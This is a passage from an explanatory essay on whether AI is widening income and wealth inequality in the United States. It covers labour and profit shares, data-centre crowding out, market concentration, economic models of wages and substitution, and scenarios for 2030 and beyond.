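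AI may also have contributed by raising prices. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centres has raised the prices of memory chips and some other goods, and that software has also become more expensive, perhaps because it now includes AI features. These increases were large enough to raise headline inflation. Higher prices for scarce chips and software increase their sellers' profits and reduce what everyone else's wages will buy, even if AI replaces no workers.

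*How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*, a briefing by Josh Bivens, chief economist at the Economic Policy Institute, reports that the profit share of non-financial companies had "declined markedly" since 2022. Bivens offered this as evidence against the fear that AI strongly favours capital. The briefing predates the profit surge of mid-2026.

The profit share and the labour share can fall together if replacing equipment takes up a larger share of income. Suppose a company has value added of 100, of which 56 goes to pay, 14 to replacing worn-out equipment and 30 to profit. It then buys AI chips that last only a few years, so replacement costs rise to 18, while pay falls to 54 and profit to 28. Bivens's observation is also compatible with Feroli's, since returns could have jumped in the pandemic and then slipped while staying above their pre-pandemic level.

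The evidence supports Daco on the years up to 2025. AI had little to do with most of the fall in the labour share. Its role is less clear in 2026, when profits rose 9 per cent in one quarter and AI companies sold far more than before. Oil, general inflation and AI all raised profits that year, and the published figures do not yet separate their effects.

### Do data centres crowd out jobs?

Krugman thinks AI is already harming workers in a different way. In June 2026 he was sceptical that it would hurt labour much, but he changed his mind because companies were spending heavily on data centres, which employ few people.

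*Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (Krugman, 2026) starts with figures from Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia University. A typical 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion and employs 50 to 150 people once it is running. The US has about $700,000 of fixed assets (buildings, machines and so on) per worker. Krugman therefore estimates that the same money would support more than 10,000 jobs elsewhere, about a hundred times as many. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the big cloud companies to spend over $10 trillion through 2032. Krugman concludes that this capital will employ roughly ten million fewer people than it would have in other industries.

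He expects people who would have worked in the missing factories to look for other jobs, which should hold down wages rather than leave ten million more people unemployed.

The argument holds only if AI investment replaces other investment rather than adding to it. Krugman (2026), in *AI Versus Everything Else*, says this happens when the economy is near full employment. Data-centre builders then compete for limited savings, which drives up interest rates. Higher rates deter people from building houses and factories, which take decades to pay for themselves, but have much less effect on companies buying chips that will be obsolete in a few years. He shows that business spending on technology has risen as a share of GDP since early 2023, while all other investment has fallen. Other investment also rose during the 1990s technology boom, because foreigners supplied much of the money.

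Bivens argues in *A hot economy for billionaires, but not for everyone else* (Economic Policy Institute, November 2026) that the race to build AI is the economy's only real source of strength, but that its benefits go to a narrow group while its costs fall on typical families. He adds that wage growth has slowed for a year because the job market is weak. Imports help to explain why so much AI spending creates so few jobs. Net imports of the large computers used for AI reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023, according to Roytburg. When a company imports a server, investment and imports rise by the same amount, so American GDP doesn't change.

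Krugman's argument that AI investment crowds out other activity assumes an economy with few idle workers and savings, whereas Bivens describes a soft job market. If Bivens is right, some of the people building data centres would otherwise have had no work, and AI investment has displaced less than Krugman thinks.

Interest rates could also have risen because the government was borrowing heavily, inflation was high, and the Federal Reserve had raised its policy rate. A chart of two lines moving in opposite directions since 2023 cannot show how much each cause contributed.

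The figure of ten million is especially uncertain because it uses an average across all kinds of assets, and the lost investment may not be average. Krugman's own evidence includes a fall in housebuilding, and a finished house, unlike a factory, employs hardly anyone. Cancelling a house still does real harm, because builders lose some months of work and a family pays higher rent.

The effect on wages also looks smaller than one might expect from ten million missing jobs. At $700,000 of assets per worker, about 160 million workers use $112 trillion of assets. If data centres displaced $10 trillion of that, workers elsewhere would have about 9 per cent less capital. In the standard model, pay falls by about a third of a per cent for every 1 per cent of capital lost, so wages would end up roughly 3 per cent lower than otherwise. That is a serious loss, larger than any effect on pay that the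 payroll studies have found, but the estimate assumes complete crowding out. In the same model, the labour share of other industries would not change. The national share would fall only because data centres pay so little of their income in wages.

The policy newsletter Slow Boring criticises the many people on the other side who subtract data centres from recent growth and conclude that growth would have been far lower without them. This calculation treats the rest of the economy as fixed. Without the boom, interest rates would presumably have been lower and other companies would have built more. Krugman has the stronger argument on this point, even if his number is too high.

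### Will a few AI companies keep the profits?

Share prices are high because investors expect AI profits to last, and whether they do depends on competition. Barr summarises a 2025 paper by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, *Concentrating Intelligence*, on why a few companies may continue to dominate the industry. Training a leading model takes huge amounts of computing power and data, and the cost is the same however many people use the model. If training costs $5 billion, a company with a billion customers has to recover $5 from each, while a rival with 50 million has to recover $100. Barr adds that AI speeds up AI research, so the company with the best model may also improve fastest.

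He contrasts this with a future in which AI becomes a cheap commodity that any small business can buy. There are signs of that too. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that costs $900 million to train today would cost $100 million in two years, so competitors could match today's leading models for far less money, even if they could not afford the newest ones. Many of the models that anyone can download are Chinese and improving quickly. Fewer than 6 per cent of American consumers who use AI were using such models in March 2026, but the models' share was growing fast on services that let technical users switch between models to save money.

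Industries that use AI, rather than make it, may also become more concentrated. Barr cites *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* by Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk and colleagues (2024), which used employees' CVs to measure how much American companies had invested in AI in the 2010s. Those that invested more grew faster in sales, employment and market value, mainly by developing new products. This growth was mostly among companies that were already large, and industries with more AI investment became more concentrated. AI was therefore favouring superstar firms without shrinking their workforces. The study predates generative AI, which small companies can pay for monthly and use without employing specialists.

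Competition would not necessarily return the money to workers. If AI became cheap, the companies selling it would earn less, but the businesses buying it would have lower costs. Those businesses might pass the savings on to customers. If they kept them, profits would move from one set of shareholders to another. Daco told Roytburg that large companies gained first in the 1990s too. Cheaper software later spread through the economy and wages rose, but low unemployment then would also have helped raise them.

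### What a fall in share prices would do

The wealth effect could also reverse suddenly. Bivens said in his briefing that the stock market "looks bubbly". Baker argues that AI companies' valuations make sense only if AI starts earning enormous sums within five years or the profits of all other American companies collapse. Futurism, which reports his essay, finds both very unlikely. Neither Bivens nor Baker can say when prices would fall, and warnings about technology shares in 1996 came four years before those shares fell.

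By the arithmetic above, if the whole AI gain disappeared, the top 1 per cent's share of wealth would fall by about 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. Wealth would be more equal, but nobody in the bottom half would be richer as a result.

Many of them could lose their jobs. Rich households would cut back on restaurants, travel and home improvements, and companies would stop building data centres. Debt could make the fall worse. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that data centres may need investment worth 3.6 per cent of GDP every year through 2032, and Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) warns that companies increasingly borrow for this in ways that hide the real risk. A crash could narrow the wealth gap but widen the income gap, since the low-paid usually suffer most when unemployment rises.

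## What stronger AI could do to the gap

A crash would reverse AI's effect on wealth. If AI keeps improving instead, its effects on wealth and pay could become much larger than any researchers have measured, and estimating them requires a model. AI would become the main cause of further divergence if it added more to a gap than all other causes combined. A small effect would be enough for the 90/50 wage ratio, because the ratio has been level since 2016. If it would have stayed level without AI, and AI raised it by 0.01 a year, the divergence would restart at close to its average pace from 1979 to 2019.

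### A smaller share of a larger output

Many people assume that workers must lose if the labour share falls. An identity shows why they may not:

average hourly pay = labour share × output per hour

If AI cuts the labour share from 60 to 54 per cent but raises output per hour from $80 to $100, average pay rises from $48 to $54 an hour.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, define the wage-maximising labour share as the labour share at which average pay is highest. The table shows how this share changes as machines do more of the work in an invented economy with a fixed amount of capital.

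| Labour share | Output per hour | Average hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $36.40 | $25.50 |
| 60% | $44.50 | $26.70 |
| 50% | $54.40 | $27.20 |
| 40% | $66.40 | $26.60 |
| 30% | $81.10 | $24.30 |

Output grows by 22 per cent each time the labour share falls by 10 percentage points. That growth is enough to raise workers' pay when their share falls from 70 to 60 per cent, because they lose only a seventh of it. When their share falls from 40 to 30 per cent, they lose a quarter of it, so their pay falls. Pay peaks at a labour share of 50 per cent, where a further fall of 1 per cent in the share (half a percentage point) would raise output by 1 per cent.

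Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on capital per hour of work. They estimate that the labour share is above this level in the United States and 11 other rich countries, so more automation should raise average pay in all of them. For the United States, they find that a 1 per cent fall in the labour share raises pay by about 2.4 per cent, and that the falling share contributed 16 per cent of real wage growth from 1954 to 2019.

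These estimates are much less convincing than the proof, because they depend on the unit used to measure capital. In the simplest version of the formula, the wage-maximising share is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of capital per hour. With $150 of capital per hour, the share is 1 ÷ ln 150, or 20 per cent, so almost any country would gain from automation. Measured in hundreds of dollars, the same capital gives a share of 1 ÷ ln 1.5, or 247 per cent, so automation would always lower pay. The formula in effect assumes that one unit of capital can do as much of an automated task as one hour of work, and nothing in the data shows which unit makes that true.

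The result also holds only if technology caused the fall in the labour share. Autor and Kausik say that if the share fell because companies gained market power or extracted rents, pay would fall too, since output would not grow to make up for it.

Their argument allows for AI to widen the gap between workers and owners while average pay rises. Whether AI would then be speeding up the fall in the labour share or restarting it depends on the baseline, which is disputed. Real hourly pay is the main figure to watch. The labour share fell in the first half of 2026, but real hourly pay, instead of rising, was slightly lower than a year earlier. Rising prices probably explain more of this than automation does, but if real pay and the labour share both kept falling for several years as AI spread, that would be strong evidence against the optimistic estimate.

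### When AI lowers pay and when it only lowers the labour share

Whether AI raises pay also depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI, which measures how readily employers use one in place of the other. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, shows that AI lowers labour's share of income once this elasticity passes a threshold, but lowers pay only past a higher threshold.

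In Yango's model, companies combine ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, with labour and AI capital. If the stock of AI capital grows by 1 per cent while ordinary capital and working hours stay the same, then:

percentage change in pay = s × (1 − α) − s × (1 − 1 ÷ σ)

Here s is AI's share of the combined income of labour and AI, α is ordinary capital's share of all income, and σ is the elasticity. The first term, the productivity effect, equals the growth in output. The second term, the displacement effect, equals the percentage fall in the labour share.

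Yango sets s at 0.206, α at 0.33 and σ at 2. A 10 per cent increase in AI capital then raises output by 10 × 0.206 × 0.67, or 1.38 per cent. It lowers the labour share by 10 × 0.206 × 0.5, or 1.03 per cent, from 53 to about 52.5 per cent of income. Pay rises by the difference between the two changes, 0.35 per cent. The price of renting AI capital falls by 4.65 per cent because there is more of it. The other two rows of the table apply the same formula to different elasticities.

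| Elasticity (σ) | Output | Labour share | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +1.38% | +0.52% | +1.90% |
| 2 | +1.38% | −1.03% | +0.35% |
| 5 | +1.38% | −1.65% | −0.27% |

The labour share falls whenever σ is above 1, but pay falls only when σ is above 1 ÷ α, or about 3. Between these two values, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of output.

Yango considers a value above 3 implausible, because published estimates range from about 0.4 to 1.3. But those estimates measure how easily capital in general replaces labour. An AI agent that can complete a whole assignment may replace a worker much more easily than a lathe or a lorry can. Most of the estimates are below 1, so applying them to AI would imply that AI raises the labour share.

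Data on companies' AI spending will give a better estimate of σ. If AI's share of companies' combined spending on labour and AI grows as AI gets cheaper, σ is above 1. If that share shrinks, σ is below 1 and the model's prediction of a falling labour share is wrong. The model can predict a widening gap between workers and owners, but it cannot predict the 90/50 ratio because it has only one kind of worker.

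### Why retraining might not narrow the pay gap

In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) divide workers into three groups. AI can replace the first group, which includes customer service staff and routine coders. The second group, which includes machine-learning engineers, builds AI and also works in other industries. The third group, which includes nurses and many managers, uses AI but neither builds it nor competes with it. In their model, the third group's pay grows in line with the economy, the builders' pay grows faster, and the replaceable workers' pay falls.

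In this model, retraining replaceable workers as builders does not narrow the gap, even though it makes builders less scarce. Suppose one hour of an engineer's work produces enough AI to do three hours of a clerk's work. If clerks earn $20 an hour, that AI sells for $60, so the engineer earns $60. Then many clerks retrain, and competition lowers engineers' pay to $57. This makes AI cheaper to produce, so the amount that replaces an hour of a clerk's work now sells for $19. Employers won't pay a clerk more than that, so clerks' pay falls to $19, and engineers still earn three times as much.

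The general formula is:

builders' pay ÷ replaceable workers' pay = (A × Φ)^(1 ÷ c)

A measures how productive AI development is, c is the builders' share of the cost of making AI, and Φ depends only on c. In the example, engineers do all the work of making AI, so c and Φ are both 1 and the ratio equals A, which is 3. The formula does not include the number of people in each group, so only a change in technology can alter the ratio.

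Retraining still benefits the people who do it, since a clerk who becomes an engineer goes from $20 to $57. The result holds only while AI is replacing some of these workers but not yet all of them. If enough people retrained, the economy could leave that phase, and the size of each group would matter again.

The model predicts that AI will widen the gap between the people who build it and the people it replaces. Few people build AI, so this would probably show up in top incomes well before it changed the 90/50 ratio. The effect on the middle of the pay scale is harder to predict, because AI could replace both well-paid programmers and low-paid call-centre staff.

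Jackson and Kanik assume that AI is a perfect substitute for the first group, so those workers' pay should fall as fast as the price of the AI that does their work. But although AI models get much more efficient every year, base pay in American payroll data has changed about as much in exposed occupations as in others. Today's AI is therefore not a perfect substitute for most of these workers, though future agents might be.

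In this model, all income goes to workers when AI companies compete, so it cannot show what happens to shareholders. If one company controls AI, it charges more and sells less. Fewer workers lose out and the pay gap widens less than under competition, but output is lower and the company keeps the profit.

### A narrower wage gap and a wider wealth gap

*AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), an International Monetary Fund paper, fits a model of both pay and wealth to a survey of British households. About 60 per cent of workers at the 90th percentile of income are in occupations where AI can do a large share of the tasks, compared with 15 per cent at the 10th percentile. High earners also own the most wealth and keep more of it in company shares.

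The table gives the predicted changes in the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 100 when one person has everything.

| Change in Gini coefficient, in points | Wages | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier automation of routine work | +2.05 | +6.89 |
| AI | −1.73 | +7.18 |

In this model, AI and earlier automation both transfer tasks from people to capital, and both expose the same share of working hours. Their effects on wages differ only because AI takes over the tasks of well-paid people, while higher productivity raises the pay of low-paid people. Wealth becomes more unequal in both cases. Companies need more capital than people will save at the old rate of return, so the return rises, and it goes mainly to those who already own a lot.

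The predicted fall in wage inequality depends on the assumption that AI replaces the workers exposed to it. Rockall and her colleagues also tried a version in which AI makes some exposed workers more productive. In that version, well-paid workers lose less, low-paid workers gain less or lose, and wage inequality may not fall. In another version, companies choose how much AI to adopt. They adopt more than in the basic model because replacing a well-paid worker saves more money, and wealth becomes still more unequal.

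The basic model therefore supports two of the four claims: that AI narrows the wage gap, and that it accelerates or restarts the divergence in wealth. The first prediction would be wrong if lawyers and analysts in exposed jobs kept getting larger raises than cleaners and carers as AI spread. The second requires AI to raise the return on capital. Feroli's figures do not yet support the second prediction, because they show that the American return stepped up around the pandemic, before ChatGPT.

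### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts numbers and dates on these effects for the United States in three scenarios, but gives no probabilities for the scenarios. It is a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI company Anthropic. The top half of the table shows what each scenario assumes about AI in 2030, and the bottom half shows the model's results.

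| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results, compared with no AI** | | | |
| Output | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
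| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average pay | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Pay of knowledge workers | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay of all other workers | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Knowledge workers here are the 62 per cent of American workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs. AI takes over some of their tasks and no one else's. Pay for electricians and nurses rises because the growing economy needs more of them and displaced office workers cannot quickly retrain for those jobs.

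In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. They receive 45 per cent of income instead of about 60 per cent, but the economy is a third larger. All the extra output goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81 per cent higher.

By these figures, knowledge workers' pay falls 34 per cent relative to everyone else's in the extreme scenario and 6 per cent in the substantial one. If they had earned 1.5 times as much as other workers, the extreme scenario would eliminate that pay gap. But nearly 18 per cent of knowledge workers would be unemployed, and wage ratios leave out people without a job. The model also pays everyone within a group the same, so it cannot show whether a few top lawyers come to earn far more than the rest.

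The effect on the top 1 per cent is easier to estimate. If the distributions of wages and capital income do not change, each one-percentage-point fall in the labour share adds 0.17 to 0.36 percentage points to the top 1 per cent's share of all income, according to the formula in the section on market concentration.

| | Fall in labour share | Added to the top 1 per cent's income share |
|---|---|---|
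| Modest | 0.6 points | 0.1 to 0.2 points |
| Substantial | 3.9 points | 0.7 to 1.4 points |
| Extreme | 14.8 points | 2.5 to 5.3 points |

For comparison, Piketty's team estimates that the rise from 1960 to 2019 was 6 points after taxes and transfers. AI would almost certainly be the main cause of any further divergence at the top in the extreme scenario, but its effect would be hard to detect in the modest one.

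#### How much depends on capital

The effect on average pay depends heavily on how quickly the economy can build data centres and other capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in the gross return on it. If it grew by only 1 per cent for the same rise in return, average pay in the extreme scenario would be 9 per cent lower than without AI, instead of 10 per cent higher. If investors would supply any amount of capital at today's return, pay would be 30 per cent higher. The labour share would fall in all three cases, to between 41 and 49 per cent.

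Workers do worst when AI replaces many of them without being much more productive than they were. In one such case, with scarce capital, output is 7.2 per cent higher than without AI, but workers' total income is lower by 4.3 per cent of GDP. Compensating the knowledge workers would use 84 per cent of the economy's gain.

Whether stronger AI mainly lowers knowledge workers' pay or puts them out of work depends on how fast employers cut wages. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjusted at once, knowledge workers' pay would be 42 per cent lower than without AI, but their unemployment rate would barely rise. If wages adjusted very slowly, their pay would be about 3 per cent higher than without AI, but 24 per cent of them would have no job.

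#### What the reviewers said

According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a summary for general readers, the economists who reviewed the paper disagreed about the range of scenarios. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others said the modest one understated changes already visible in the data. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. More than one argued that AI could speed up technological progress much more than the model allows. The model also leaves out advanced robots, which could take over the manual work that becomes so well paid in the extreme scenario.

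The labour share starts at a conventional 60 per cent, well above the 52.8 per cent that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports for businesses, so only the predicted changes can be compared with official figures.

All three scenarios begin with AI doing about 1.4 per cent of the economy's work tasks in mid-2026. By 2030, it does 4 per cent in the modest scenario, 12 per cent in the substantial one and 30 per cent in the extreme one. Almost all of the difference appears after 2027, so the small effects up to now do not rule out any of the scenarios. If AI still did only 4 or 5 per cent of tasks in 2030, the two larger scenarios would be wrong. If it did 12 per cent and knowledge workers' pay had kept up with that of electricians and nurses, the model would be wrong about which workers lose out.

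### If AI could do nearly all work

All the scenarios for 2030 leave some kinds of work to people. Anthropic (2026) says in a policy paper that AI could eventually become a general substitute for human labour, and notes that some economists have modelled futures in which output doubles but wages collapse. Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, argue that people's incomes would then depend on their ownership of capital.

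Yango also works out the limiting case, in which σ is infinite. In this case, no employer pays a person more than it costs to rent AI that does the same work. The table shows this case for a country with 100 workers who each earn $60,000 before AI arrives.

| AI's capacity, in full-time workers | Labour share | Pay if other capital stays the same | Pay if other capital grows in step |
|---|---|---|---|
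| 0 | 67% | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| 100 | 34% | $48,000 | $60,000 |
| 900 | 7% | $28,000 | $60,000 |

In the last column, the country builds enough factories, vehicles and land improvements to keep all its human and artificial workers equipped. Output rises tenfold, but everyone's pay stays the same and all of the gain goes to people who own capital.

Suppose two households each earn $60,000 in wages, and one owns $100,000 of shares while the other owns $10 million. With a return of 6 per cent, their incomes are $66,000 and $660,000, a ratio of 10. If wages disappeared, their incomes would be $6,000 and $600,000, a ratio of 100. The richer household could also reinvest most of its income, while the poorer one would have to sell its shares to cover basic living costs.

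A shortage of workers normally limits this process. When capital grows faster than the workforce, workers become scarce relative to machines, so the return on capital tends to fall and pay tends to rise. If AI can do any job, investors can add AI workers as easily as machines, and labor never becomes scarce.

One objection is that some work will always need people. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 per cent of tasks and the labour share falls by a quarter, yet average pay still rises because the work AI cannot do becomes more valuable. That effect could last a long time if people insist on human nurses, teachers or judges. But the objection contradicts the premise that AI can replace nearly all labour, and work that needs people would protect most of them only if there were enough of it to employ them.

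Another objection is that even if ownership of capital would decide incomes, it need not stay concentrated, because governments can spread it. Autor and Kausik give the example of Norway, which puts its oil profits into a national fund that probably benefits most of its citizens. Governments could instead tax capital, but this may be costly while the economy still needs people to invest. In the version of the IMF model where companies choose how much AI to adopt, a 15 per cent capital tax lowers the Gini coefficient for wealth by 3.7 points after transfers but reduces output by 26.9 per cent.

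Third, competition could destroy the profits of today's AI companies, so that their shareholders do not end up owning most of the capital. That would change who was rich, but it would not help a household that owned nothing and could no longer sell its work.

Trammell and Patel's argument is sound if AI and robots can replace people in nearly all work. AI would then be by far the main cause of further divergence. The United States is far from that point, since workers still receive about half of all income and AI does a small percentage of their tasks. Pay and the return on capital would show whether the country was getting closer. If pay rose and the return on capital fell as companies added AI and machines, workers would still be in short supply. If the return stayed high year after year while pay stagnated, even in jobs that combine physical and computer work, the argument would be much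 stronger.
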